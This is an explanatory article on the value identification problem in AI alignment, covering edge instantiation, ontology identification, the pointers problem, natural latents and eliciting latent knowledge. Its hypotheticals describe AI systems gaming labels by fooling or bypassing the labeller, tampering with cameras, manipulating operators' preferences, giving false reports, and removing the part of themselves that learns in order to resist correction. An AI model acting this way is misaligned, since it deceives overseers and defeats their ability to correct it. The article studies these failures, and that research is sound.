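# The value identification problem: locating intended goals in an AI's world-model

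## What the problem is and why goals are hard to specify

The value identification problem is how to pick out, for a very capable AI, the outcomes people want, so that it does not aim at something that merely resembles them. It belongs to AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems do what people intend. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), named the problem on Arbital, a website of reference articles. Much of the argument comes from his MIRI colleague Soares (2015), who asked in *The Value Learning Problem* how anyone could build a machine that reliably learns what to value and then acts as its operators intended.

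Both authors have in mind a machine that uses data to build a world-model, an internal representation of how its environment works, and uses that model to predict the results of its actions. It also has a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome. The agent searches through its available actions and takes the one whose predicted outcome has the highest number. When outcomes are uncertain, it compares actions by their average number, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. Soares grants that this is a simplification, but it shows why a mistake in the utility function matters. If the function rates a terrible outcome highest and the agent can reach it, nothing else in the design prevents the agent from bringing it about.

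Arbital's *Value identification problem* defines the problem as "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent" and distinguishing them from other outcomes. The page lists six difficulties. Two are the happiness maximizer and the closely related edge instantiation, in which an AI told to make people happy fills the universe with the smallest objects that can be happy. Two more concern the gap between sensor data and the world. If the goal is to cure cancer and the programmers show the AI healthy patients, the AI receives a pattern of webcam pixels, and something has to connect the pixels to the patients. The AI must also aim for a state of the outside world, not merely a certain sensory input. Goal-concept identification is the difficulty of asking for a strawberry and getting a real one instead of a plastic one. Ontology identification is the difficulty of tying a utility function to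 a world-model whose form nobody knows in advance.

*Fully updated deference*, a page on a neighbouring topic, states the requirement more strongly. Ideally there would be a function that takes "a complete but purely physical description of the universe" and returns its value as people intend it. A superintelligence would presumably be good at working out the physical facts, so the missing piece is the step from facts to value. A fairly short rule for deriving human values from evidence about humans might supply that step, even if the values themselves would fill volumes, so nobody would have to write out a utility function by hand. According to the page, every formal proposal for such a rule as of 2017 had failed immediately.

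The term "value identification" has other uses. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Soares with the value learning problem but uses the term to mean finding out which values are relevant to a given decision.

### Understanding, specifying and pursuing

An AI may understand what people want, meaning that it can predict what they would approve of. People may have a usable specification of what they want, one they can give to a machine and use to score outcomes. And the AI may pursue what people want, choosing its actions accordingly. Each of these can be true without the others, and the later dispute over what GPT-4 showed arises largely because writers have different ones in mind.

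Soares uses contraception to show that an agent can understand the goal it was meant to have without pursuing it. Natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, but people who learn this do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. They understand the process that made them and keep the preferences they had. Soares warns against treating natural selection as a person, and the analogy is loose because selection had no actual intentions. But it does show that an agent can understand such a goal without adopting it, which is all Soares needs. Designers therefore have to build the system to act on its understanding.

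*Learning values versus learning knowledge* gives a reason for caution about the obvious approach of using an AI's own understanding to specify its goals. A concept that is accurate when used for prediction may not stay accurate when used as a target. An AI that only needs to know what people mean by "chocolate bars" benefits from getting the meaning exactly right. If its programmers instead tell it to create chocolate bars and let it learn the definition, it has an incentive to shift the definition towards things that are easier to make.

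### Writing the goal by hand

Soares begins with the attempt to write the goal down directly. Suppose the task is to cure cancer by finding a process that removes cancerous cells without harming the patient. Nothing in that wording rules out stealing resources, covering the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnapping test subjects. The programmers did not want those things, but they left out the prohibitions because no human colleague would need them. Ordinary engineering has the same problem on a smaller scale. When asked what they want from a self-driving car, people answer "collision avoidance", the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh says in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020). But a car that puts safety above everything drives slowly and brakes so much that its passengers feel sick.

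An omission of this sort is an annoyance with a weak optimizer, but Soares argues that it becomes much worse with a strong one. His main example is Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a simple system to recognize positive human emotions from faces, voices and body language, and then build an intelligent machine to bring about as many of them as possible. Soares describes the possible results along three axes: the number of human-shaped objects that seem happy, their average size, and their average moral worth. Nearly all human experience lies in a small region where the objects are about two metres tall and matter morally, but the goal covers only the number. The machine would get the highest number by making the objects small and easy to produce, so it would make vast quantities of tiny animatronic figures that trigger the recognizer. Hibbard acknowledged the flaw in 2012.

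Arbital's *Edge instantiation* stresses that the machine picks the highest-scoring of the things that might count as a smile, not a random one, and that the highest score tends to lie at the edge of what is possible. The problem is therefore not one of ambiguous instructions. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell making the same point, that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

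Russell remarks that an optimizer will often set the variables its objective omits to extreme values. Soares supports this with an analogy to linear programming, where the maximum sits at a corner of the permitted region. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a related theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by L attributes, all of which a person values, and give a robot an objective that includes only J < L of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one in its objective, so the state would not be final.

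"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Total utility is A + B + C + D, and users' limited attention imposes the constraint A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Utility is highest when all four equal 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only A + B raises A and B to about 7.1 each and leaves C and D at zero, for a total of about 14. If the feed began with varied content and a healthy community, total utility may well have been higher before the system optimized it.

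Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that pushing the unmentioned attributes to their minimum need not be a disaster. The loss is unlimited only if no attribute can grow or shrink without bound while total utility stays above a fixed level, and if the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. The mathematics cannot tell us whether human values meet these conditions. Optimization also magnifies errors other than omission. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies a reward function that includes the true goal but also slightly rewards a means to it. In its main example, the agent earns the most reward by staying at the means indefinitely, because reaching the goal gives a large reward once and then commits the agent to a long wait without reward.

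The natural response is to add a rule against each bad outcome, such as requiring real humans if Hibbard's machine would build animatronics, and then forbidding drugs if it would drug those humans. Soares replies that the machine would still be maximizing the count and would turn to the closest alternative still allowed, such as stimulating the pleasure centres of the brain directly. Arbital gives a similar series of examples, in which an agent that has to fill a cauldron floods the workshop. If the agent is forbidden to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other agents to carry the water. If the goal is all-or-nothing, with a score of 1 for four buckets or more and 0 otherwise, the agent still gains by raising the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, which justifies more agents and more water. Even an agent that accepts any plan with an expected score above 0.999 may flood the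 room, because that plan also meets the threshold and a component that proposes plans may rank it first.

These thought experiments assume a relentless searcher. Soares also gives one real case, from 2002, when Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. The result harmed nobody and is little evidence about catastrophe, but it shows that a search can use a feature of the world its designers had not considered, which makes it hard to judge whether a goal is safe by inspecting it in advance. In a footnote, Soares calls machines that optimize less hard a promising avenue but does not develop the idea.

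### Learning the goal from examples

Programmers can't write a rule that recognizes cats in video, but they can train a system to do it. Soares proposes teaching values the same way. People would label outcomes as good or bad, and the machine would use those labels to adjust how it rates outcomes in its world-model. Hibbard came to hold a similar view in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which argues that statistical learning may succeed where rules fail, as it had in machine translation. The book also describes a chicken-and-egg problem, in which powerful AI is needed to learn human values, but knowledge of human values is needed to make powerful AI ethical.

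Learning goals from examples moves the difficulty into the choice of training data. Soares illustrates this with an old machine-learning parable. A classifier learns to tell photographs of woods with hidden tanks from photographs of empty woods, and does very well on the pictures held back for testing, but fails on new ones. The photographers had taken the empty woods on a sunny day and the tanks on a cloudy one, and the classifier had learned to detect brightness. Similarly, suppose a training set contains happy people, labelled good, and pointless suffering, labelled bad. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, in which case animatronic figures would again count as valuable. An animatronic figure labelled worthless would rule this out, but the programmers are unlikely to think of including one. Testing is unlikely to expose the gap,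 because the programmers will probably overlook the same cases in the tests that they overlooked in the training set.

Soares concludes that the system itself must identify which dimensions the data leave open and ask about them. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, frame this as a technical problem called ambiguity identification: given a training set and a world-model, find the dimensions that the training data neglect. They suggest generating queries that resemble earlier examples but differ along the doubtful dimension. They proposed this as research and gave no method. Any data set leaves countless dimensions open, and most are irrelevant. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second about elevation, and doesn't ask whether brains are necessary until long after the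 programmers have lost interest.

### Learning the goal from a model of the operator

A system that knew something about people would ask about the brains first, so the next step is to have the machine model its operator, extract the operator's preferences from the model, and rate outcomes by those preferences. One such technique is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent is maximizing from its behavior. Soares objects that the existing versions define preferences over what the operator observes. Suppose an operator's friend must go into hiding. The machine can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well, and spend the savings on making the operator's life more pleasant. An operator who trusts the report may prefer what they observe in the second case, though hardly anyone would choose it knowing the facts.

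Defining preferences over the world rather than over observations would handle the case of the friend, but not that of a machine that can change what its operator wants. If the ratings depend on what the operator wants, the machine can score well by making the operator want something easy to achieve. Banning the machine from influencing the operator would not work, because every question it asks influences the operator somehow. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, found that the incentive to manipulate can be removed completely for agents that work with probability distributions over utility functions, but knew of no general agent with the required features.

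*Fully updated deference* describes a limit to making an agent uncertain about its utility function. Such an agent may let people correct it for a while, because it can learn from their behaviour. Once it has learned all it can from them, it has no further reason to defer. If its rule for learning from people was wrong, it ends up with the wrong values and a motive to resist correction. The outcome therefore depends on that rule, which somebody had to specify.

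Operators cannot specify some goals, such as doing what they would want if they had more knowledge and more time to think. To work out what they would want, a machine might search for the moral arguments that would bring them to a settled view. Soares points out that the most persuasive argument a superintelligence can find may not be valid, and that asking people to evaluate it may ruin their judgement.

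### The premise that value is complex and fragile

All of this depends on the thesis that human values are complex and fragile, which Soares assumes and explicitly declines to defend. Arbital's *Complexity of value* explains that no short program captures what people care about, so an AI that had to do right without further study of humans would need a great deal of data built in. To make this intuitive, the page reproduces the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, friendship, beauty, freedom and adventure. Fragility is the further claim that a small error in the specification can lose nearly all the value. If a full description took 1,000 bytes, an AI with 950 of them might achieve none of the value rather than 95% of it, for example because the missing bytes required somebody to be conscious to enjoy the result.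 LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling nine digits of a ten-digit telephone number correctly.

The case that human values are complex is suggestive at best. Arbital notes that hardly any random 1,000-byte string can be compressed, but human values are the product of evolution and culture, so they may have more structure than a random string. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that they do, because people value many things as means to others, and a learner that represents these relations can predict values it has never observed. Arbital offers a partial answer, which is that a means may stop serving its end when a powerful machine pursues that end. A little more freedom usually makes people a little happier, but a machine that optimized only for happiness would find better ways to produce it. The two positions are compatible,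 since structure may help a machine predict that people value freedom, but the specification must still include freedom if people value it for its own sake.

Soares's argument depends only partly on the premise that value is complex and fragile. If value were simple, someone could write it down in full, and the outcome with the highest score would be the one people wanted, however extreme it looked. If value were complex but not fragile, omissions would make the outcome somewhat worse, but a patched or roughly learned goal would often be good enough. In either case, the lesson of the contraction example would still hold, because it does not depend on how complicated the goal is, and the goal would still have to be connected to the world. One commenter on Arbital's page remarks that even if everyone were certain they wanted only as much diamond as possible, people would still be far from ready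 to commit irrevocably to a concrete specification of that goal.

The harm from a misspecified objective also depends on whether people can correct it later. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person who gives the robot one permanent, incomplete objective ends up worse off than at the start. A person who can replace the objective at regular intervals ends up better off, even under adversarial assumptions about how the robot behaves between replacements. This is a reason for hope if the robot accepts the replacement. Soares doubts that it would by default, because a machine that rates animatronics highly, and can foresee that more training data would lower the rating, has a reason to remove the part of itself that learns.

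## Keeping a goal attached when the world-model changes

Even a goal that is easy to state exactly has to be connected to a world-model, and that connection can break when the model changes. The standard example is the diamond maximizer, a hypothetical agent with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to create as much diamond as possible. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines diamond as carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. The agent's utility is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way. The goal is deliberately simple, to set aside the complexity of human values.

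A simplified version of the agent runs on a computer separate from the world it acts on and faces no other agents like itself. The main remaining difficulty is ontology identification, which covers both world-models that change and those whose form is unknown from the start. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* splits this difficulty into two. The first is the unknown substrate, where programmers may not know what the world is ultimately made of. They might define carbon by its protons, and protons by their quarks, and later learn that quarks are made of something else. The second is the unknown representation, where programmers may know exactly what diamond is and still be unable to find it inside the agent's model.

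### Counting diamonds inside a model

Both difficulties show up in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its sensory inputs and rewards. Each hypothesis is a program that predicts inputs from the agent's actions, and AIXI gives more weight to programs that have predicted well. A finite variant, AIXI-tl, considers only programs that are shorter than a fixed length and finish within a fixed time.

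If AIXI has a webcam, its programmers know that a program's output is a prediction of the webcam's bits, but they don't know what the rest of the program represents. One successful program might model the room atom by atom. Another, in an extreme example from Arbital, simulates a whole universe, finds an advanced civilization that evolves there, and gets that civilization to predict the bits. A diamond counter would have to work on both, and there is no general rule for counting the diamonds that an arbitrary program represents. Asking for pictures of diamonds instead wouldn't work, because the agent could build a device that seizes the webcam and shows it pictures.

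The programmers could restrict the agent's hypotheses to ones they can read. Suppose they know about atoms but not nuclei, and they build AIXI-atomic, which considers only simulated universes of classical atoms. Every simulation uses the same format, in which carbon is an object of type 6 followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects. This solves the problem of the unknown representation, but the real universe is nuclear and quantum-mechanical, so none of the agent's hypotheses describes it directly. The simplest hypothesis that still fits the experiments is a universe containing an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. AIXI-atomic would therefore try to maximize diamond in that imagined universe.

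Adding nuclear hypotheses doesn't help if the utility function finds no type-6 objects in them. Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.999999 to nuclear physics and 0.000001 to the atomic computer. It can turn a mountain of graphite into diamond, or it can use the same resources to signal to whoever runs the computer, in the hope that they will make diamond outside. Under the nuclear hypothesis the function rates both actions 0. Under the atomic hypothesis, let it rate the graphite plan 0 and the signalling plan 100. The expected utilities are then:

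- graphite: 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × 0 = 0
- signalling: 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × 100 = 0.0001

The agent only compares actions, so it doesn't matter that 0.0001 is small. If the function had recognized six-proton nuclei as carbon and rated the graphite plan 100 under nuclear physics, that plan would have scored 99.9999 and the agent would have chosen it. An agent that gave nuclear universes no probability would behave just like one that rates everything in them 0, which is why Arbital describes AIXI-atomic as caring only about diamond made of fundamental carbon.

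A goal learned from examples can fail in the same way. Soares imagines programmers who label training outcomes by how much diamond they contain, using a hand-written tool that finds the atoms in the system's first world-model. Once the system switches to a nuclear model, the tool may find no atoms, in which case the labels would no longer apply to anything.

The commonsense response is for the agent to decide that a carbon atom "really" is a nucleus with six protons and keep making diamond. Arbital calls the problem of getting an agent to do this the utility rebinding problem, and its page offers no candidate formula. Writing today's physics into the agent would avoid this particular failure, but people have known about quantum fields for only about a century, and those may not be the most fundamental level either.

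A change in how the agent represents the world is a more likely trigger than new physics. A realistic agent would use a world-model with several levels, thinking about wings when it designs an aircraft and about atoms when it does chemistry. If it found a more efficient way to represent diamond, a rule that counted diamond using the old representation would stop working, even though the physics was the same. The agent could ask its programmers what to do, but its goal would then have to refer to the programmers, and the agent might lose track of them just as it lost track of carbon.

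### Translating utilities from the old model

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to carry a utility function from an old model to a new one. It applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. Call the old model O₀, the new one O₁, and the old utility function U₀. The method looks for a map φ that turns each state s of the new model into a probability distribution over states r of the old one. The new utility is the average of the old utilities under that distribution:

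U₁(s) = Σ φ(r | s) U₀(r), summed over the old states r.

To choose φ, de Blanc also introduces a map back from the old model to the new. If we translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict there what an action will do, and translate the prediction back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same must hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar observations. A search program adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch as small as possible, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

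In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best map from the new corridor to the old one found in ten runs matches each end to its counterpart, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It maps the new middle square to the old second with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. As intended, the right-hand end keeps its utility of 1 and every other square gets 0.

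The example works partly because the goal sits at an end of the corridor, where the two models match cleanly. If the agent had wanted the old third square, the same map would have given the new fourth square a utility of 1 and the new middle square 0.496. These utilities come from the geometry of the corridor and not from anything the designers wanted, though they might be a reasonable compromise. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and mainly hoped to start a discussion. The method needs sensors and actuators that stay the same, doesn't cover continuous models, and is too slow for large ones. The programmers must also be able to write the first model and its utilities by hand, so the method doesn't help them find diamond in a model they cannot read.

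### When redrawing a category is a value judgement

Because the new utilities are averages of old ones, two new states that correspond to the same old state always receive the same utility. This is often right, but a better model may reveal a difference between the two states that the designers would have cared about had they known of it. Comparing the two models' predictions cannot settle whether such a difference matters.

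Carbon-14 is a simple case. It has six protons and forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon-12, but it has two more neutrons. A diamond maximizer whose goal predates the discovery of neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Arbital's definition of diamond includes carbon-14 by allowing any number of neutrons, but only someone who already knew about neutrons could have written it.

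Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, meaning a being that people should care a lot about. Someone used to valuing whole human minds learns that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have some of them. Chimpanzees' brains are built much like humans', but chimpanzees have a smaller frontal cortex and no recursive language. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether chimpanzees are people, and restating "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities would decide that question.

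Utility rebinding is partly technical and partly moral, and Arbital suggests separating the two parts. A system might first learn to rebind the clear cases, such as carbon-12, then identify the doubtful ones and ask about them. This division seems sensible, though it requires the system to recognize which cases are doubtful.

### Is the difficulty only an artifact of hard-coding?

An unsigned comment on Arbital's page objects that the diamond example makes the problem look harder than it is, since hardly anyone expects to give an advanced AI its goal by writing down a model of the world and marking the valuable parts. If the AI instead learns what a "programmer" is from its perceptions, it can use the same learning process to work out what programmers are under a new theory of physics. More likely still, its beliefs about what the word refers to will change along with its beliefs about physics.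 A follow-up comment six months later calls the problem an artifact of the toy example, where the goal is simple enough that people are tempted to specify it by hand. It adds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently raised the same objection, and that people at MIRI fell back on a subtler, unpublished justification.

The objection is a good one against AIXI-atomic, which fails because its designers fixed the format of every hypothesis in advance. But people regularly reattach their concepts when their understanding of the world changes. Chemists, for example, did not stop caring about carbon when physicists discovered the nucleus. Soares sees promise in having an AI system do the same. The system might use the methods that infer its world-model from sense data to infer what its training labels describe as well. After each improvement to the model, it could reinterpret the old training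 data and reattach the labels. But Soares thought that formalizing this, let alone using it, would require new ideas. In particular, researchers would need to understand how a system builds models with several levels, because a label such as "happy person" belongs at a higher level than atoms.

The two positions partly agree. The comment accepts that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a genuine problem, but finds this a strange way to attack it. Arbital accepts that ontology identification is among the problems more likely to be averted in practice, for instance if programmers can read changes to the AI's representation as fast as they happen. They still disagree about whether relearning a concept is enough. An AI that relearns "carbon" perfectly will know that carbon-14 behaves like carbon in chemical reactions, but its old training data cannot show whether its designers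 would want carbon-14 counted. Its goal must also refer to whatever the learning process currently identifies as carbon, rather than to a structure in the old model.

Arbital's own suggestions also tend to rely on learning. One is to restrict the agent to hypotheses written in a causal language that is general enough to describe any environment but organized so that a program can search the hypotheses for categories. The program could look for the causes of pictures of diamonds, or for things bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedron, and it could run again after every change to the model. This would work only if the best hypotheses in such a language contained a category for diamond.

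### When the human's model is wrong

So far, the programmers' concept of diamond has been sound and the trouble has come from the AI's model. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) considers what happens when people's own model may be wrong. It treats a person as an agent with a world-model who chooses actions to maximize expected utility, E[u(X)]. The variables X are mostly latent, meaning that the person infers them rather than observing them directly. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are latent in this sense, because the eye receives only light.

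As with the friend in hiding, people care about what actually happens, not their estimate of it, even when they will never learn the truth. Wentworth describes an AI that learns values by showing people pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank them. In some of these worlds, a genocide is happening in a country that gets little news coverage. People rank a world low when they notice mass graves in the news pictures, but they usually notice nothing, so the AI learns that they prefer genocides to stay out of the news. Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead would work only if they could predict the consequences, and a premodern person could not even have conceived of genetic engineering.

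A person's utility depends only on the variables in that person's world-model, and some of those variables may not correspond to anything in the world. Wentworth's example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that uses the person's model will predict the world badly, but the things the person cares about may not appear in the AI's own, better model. The pointers problem is to find what in the world, or in another world-model, corresponds to a person's latent variables, and to define "corresponds". At the time, Wentworth considered this the main conceptual barrier to alignment.

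Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, separates this mismatch of ontologies from several problems that people confuse with it: people lack the processing power to evaluate their own values fully, their behaviour fits many different utility functions, and an AI that is still uncertain about human values may have a reason to manipulate them. The mismatch would remain even if someone extracted a person's values and beliefs exactly, because those values would still be expressed in terms the AI does not use.

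Demski uses depression as an example. People talk about it as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. In the example, an AI uses this second model and has no variable for depression, while people cannot understand the model. The AI should not try to convince people that depression is gone, but it would also do poorly if it went back to their cruder model.

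Wentworth's framing suggests looking for the best translation between the two models, but Demski doubts that a good one will always exist and would want the system to fail gracefully when it doesn't. Demski proposes instead that people should have reason, within their own model, to believe that the AI's estimate of depression tracks the truth, perhaps better than their own does, much as they might trust a brilliant psychiatrist. The target has to be agreement with the truth as people conceive it, because an AI rewarded for agreeing with people's estimates could succeed by fooling them.

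Demski also reworks the ghost example, because the original poses little problem if nobody has to please ghosts that don't exist. In the new version, a society explains honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives as ways of pleasing its ancestors' ghosts. If its members learned that there were no ghosts, they might keep all those values, drop every value they had explained by ghosts, or try to work out which ones they would have held anyway. An AI could perhaps predict their reaction, but they might not trust that reaction and might want time and help to think it through. As in the chimpanzee example, people with a better model still have to decide what to value.

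### Natural latents

Some concepts seem to carry over between very different minds. Wentworth notes that an alien could recognize the pattern people call a tree, because examining one tree helps predict others. If the concepts that matter to people are all like this, an AI would probably have them too. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when such a match is guaranteed. As evidence that matches are common, they point out that babies learn words from a few examples and that different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations.

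Their setting has two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models give the same probabilities to some observables X₁ and X₂ but may explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂.

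The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Either of two well-separated regions of the gas is enough to determine it, and once it is known, the details of one region provide no further information about the other.

The main theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy mediation. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. Suppose two cameras photograph the same coin, and each picture shows which side is up along with the dust on that camera's lens. The dust on one lens is unrelated to the dust on the other. Alice's latent is the side of the coin, which meets both conditions for being natural. Bob's latent might be the side together with the dust on the first lens, which also explains what the photographs share. Alice's latent can be determined from Bob's, but his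 can't be determined from hers because the side of the coin reveals nothing about the dust.

The "only if" half has a short proof. Bob could use the first photograph as his latent, because the two photographs are independent given the first. He could also use the second. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in both cases, each photograph alone must determine it, which is the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version, in which small failures of the conditions leave only a little uncertainty about Alice's latent once Bob's is known.

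This is an advance on hoping that two minds will share concepts, but it leaves much of the pointers problem open. The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree on the probabilities of the observables and on how to divide them up. A person and a far better predictor may agree about coins, but the first assumption fails where the person's model predicts badly, which is where the pointers problem is hardest. Natural latents also do not always exist. Depression would probably not be one if the observables were single symptoms, because poor sleep alone does not establish that somebody is depressed, and symptoms that reinforce one another remain related once the diagnosis is known. Where the theorem does apply, it guarantees that a translation exists but does not provide a way to find it inside a neural network.

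The theorem also does not show that what people value is natural in this sense. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a blog post from June 2026, criticizes work on natural latents for repeatedly discussing gases, dogs, trees and biased coins but rarely friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. The post proposes test concepts ranging from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness, but does not yet construct latents for any of them.

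Comments on the post suggest what may make the harder items on the list difficult. One commenter doubts that "chair" is natural, because stools and aeroplane seats share little except that one person can sit on them. Another proposes honesty as a test, and asks whether setting an ant trap is dishonest. Most people would say no, perhaps because they don't regard ants as beings they communicate with, and the commenter worries that a superintelligence might regard humans the same way. A third points out that calling something dishonest usually includes disapproving of it. If so, an AI could learn where honesty ends only by learning which deceptive acts people condemn.

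## Telling the intended concept from what the labels measure

Even when a person and an AI share a concept, labelled examples may fail to pick it out, as they did with the photographs of tanks. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* illustrates this with an AI that has to put a strawberry on a pedestal in front of its webcam. During training, one person places objects on the pedestal, and a second person, the labeller, presses a button on seeing a strawberry there. Each label comes at the end of a causal chain:

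strawberry → strawberry on the pedestal → labeller sees it → labeller judges it to be a strawberry → labeller presses the button

The people want the AI to learn about the strawberry, but the later links in the chain from the strawberry to the label also separate the positive examples from the negative ones. After training, the AI might earn a positive label by making a plastic strawberry that fools the labeller, or by building a small robot that presses the button.

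Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* covers the simpler problem of getting the AI to pursue a causal goal, which is about the strawberry itself, rather than a sensory goal, which is about the strawberry's picture on the webcam. As a test case, it suggests building an algorithm that can fool its own senses and showing that the algorithm pursues the real object anyway. That would be progress, but a causal goal can still be the wrong one, because a plastic strawberry and a pressed button are also real things outside the AI.

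### Why better prediction favours the wrong concept

Suppose the labeller judges 1,000 objects, mistakes five plastic strawberries for real ones, and mislabels five other objects by a slip of the finger. The concept "strawberry" then fits 990 of the labels, "what the labeller believes is a strawberry" fits 995, and "whatever gets the button pressed" fits all 1,000.

Concepts further along the causal chain predict the labels better because they include the effects of everything earlier in the chain. A strawberry's shape affects the button press through the labeller's judgement, so an accurate model of the button already accounts for the shape. A concept of strawberries, however, doesn't account for accidental button presses. In Arbital's example, the labeller slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry, and the AI can predict that label only by taking the peel into account.

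A learner that prefers simple concepts might still choose "strawberry" and treat the ten bad labels as exceptions. Recording which ten of the 1,000 labels are wrong takes about 78 bits, so this choice is simpler if a model of the labeller's mistakes would take more than that. With a million labels and the same error rate, the list of exceptions would take about 81,000 bits. Collecting more labels of the same quality therefore makes the learner more likely to choose the wrong concept. Arbital adds that the problem may appear only once the AI is capable enough to understand the labeller's psychology, by which time it may have passed all its early tests.

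Experiments don't help the AI find the intended concept. To find out whether the label means "strawberry" or "what the labeller believes", the AI could show the labeller a convincing fake. The labeller would press the button, which is evidence for "what the labeller believes". To test that concept against "button pressed", the AI could press the button itself while the pedestal is empty, and the result would favour "button pressed". Adding another person to override mistaken labels only adds a step between the strawberry and the label, because the AI could fool or bypass that person too.

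One remedy Arbital discusses is a conservative AI that stays close to the labelled examples. If every strawberry in training came from one supermarket, it would buy the same brand there. This rules out plastic fakes, but also most of the new solutions that make a capable AI worth having. Another remedy is for the AI to ask people which concept they mean. It would have to describe the alternatives, because testing them in real experiments would give the wrong answer, and people would have to trust its descriptions.

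A more specialized remedy is to make the AI learn a direct relation between the object and the label, without modelling the labeller or the button. According to Arbital, existing machine learning could make a start on this. But the AI might still model the labeller indirectly, by learning properties of the object so complicated that they amount to a description of what fools the labeller. Designers could limit the complexity of the strawberry concept, or force everything the AI infers about the labeller into one part of its model. To check that either safeguard was working, they would need to tell which parts of the learned model are about strawberries and which are about people.

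### The SmartVault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, focused its early work on a closely related problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to report what it knows, including facts its overseers cannot see. They call this problem ELK. Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI operates to protect a diamond.

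The AI's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions that lead to videos they would rate highly. Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow, so a plan that lets a robber replace the diamond with a fake, or that puts a false picture in front of the camera, could get a top rating. But to predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering.

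Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and they can tell what happened. They hope it will also answer honestly in cases they can't follow.

To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which and probabilities show how. The two networks describe the same world with different variables. For example, the predictor might have a separate variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has a single variable for where the diamond is.

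One possible reporter is the direct translator, which computes the human's variables from the predictor's. It finds the points where there is diamond and reports whether they are in the vault. Another is the human simulator, which takes only the actions and the video and predicts what a person who saw them would believe. If a robber steals the diamond in plain view, both report that it is gone. If the robber leaves a perfect fake, the direct translator still reports that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator reports that it is safe.

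The training data contain only cases that people can judge, so if the labels have no errors, the two reporters fit them equally well, and choosing between them requires a criterion other than fit. Similarly, if the strawberry labeller made no mistakes, all three concepts would fit all 1,000 labels.

Arbital puts more weight on labelling errors, which favour the human simulator because it can copy them. Christiano and colleagues expect errors to be easier to handle. They suggest penalizing an answer only when people are confident that another answer is better, and training AI critics to point out where people may be wrong. A training method that already favoured the direct translator could also tolerate some bad labels.

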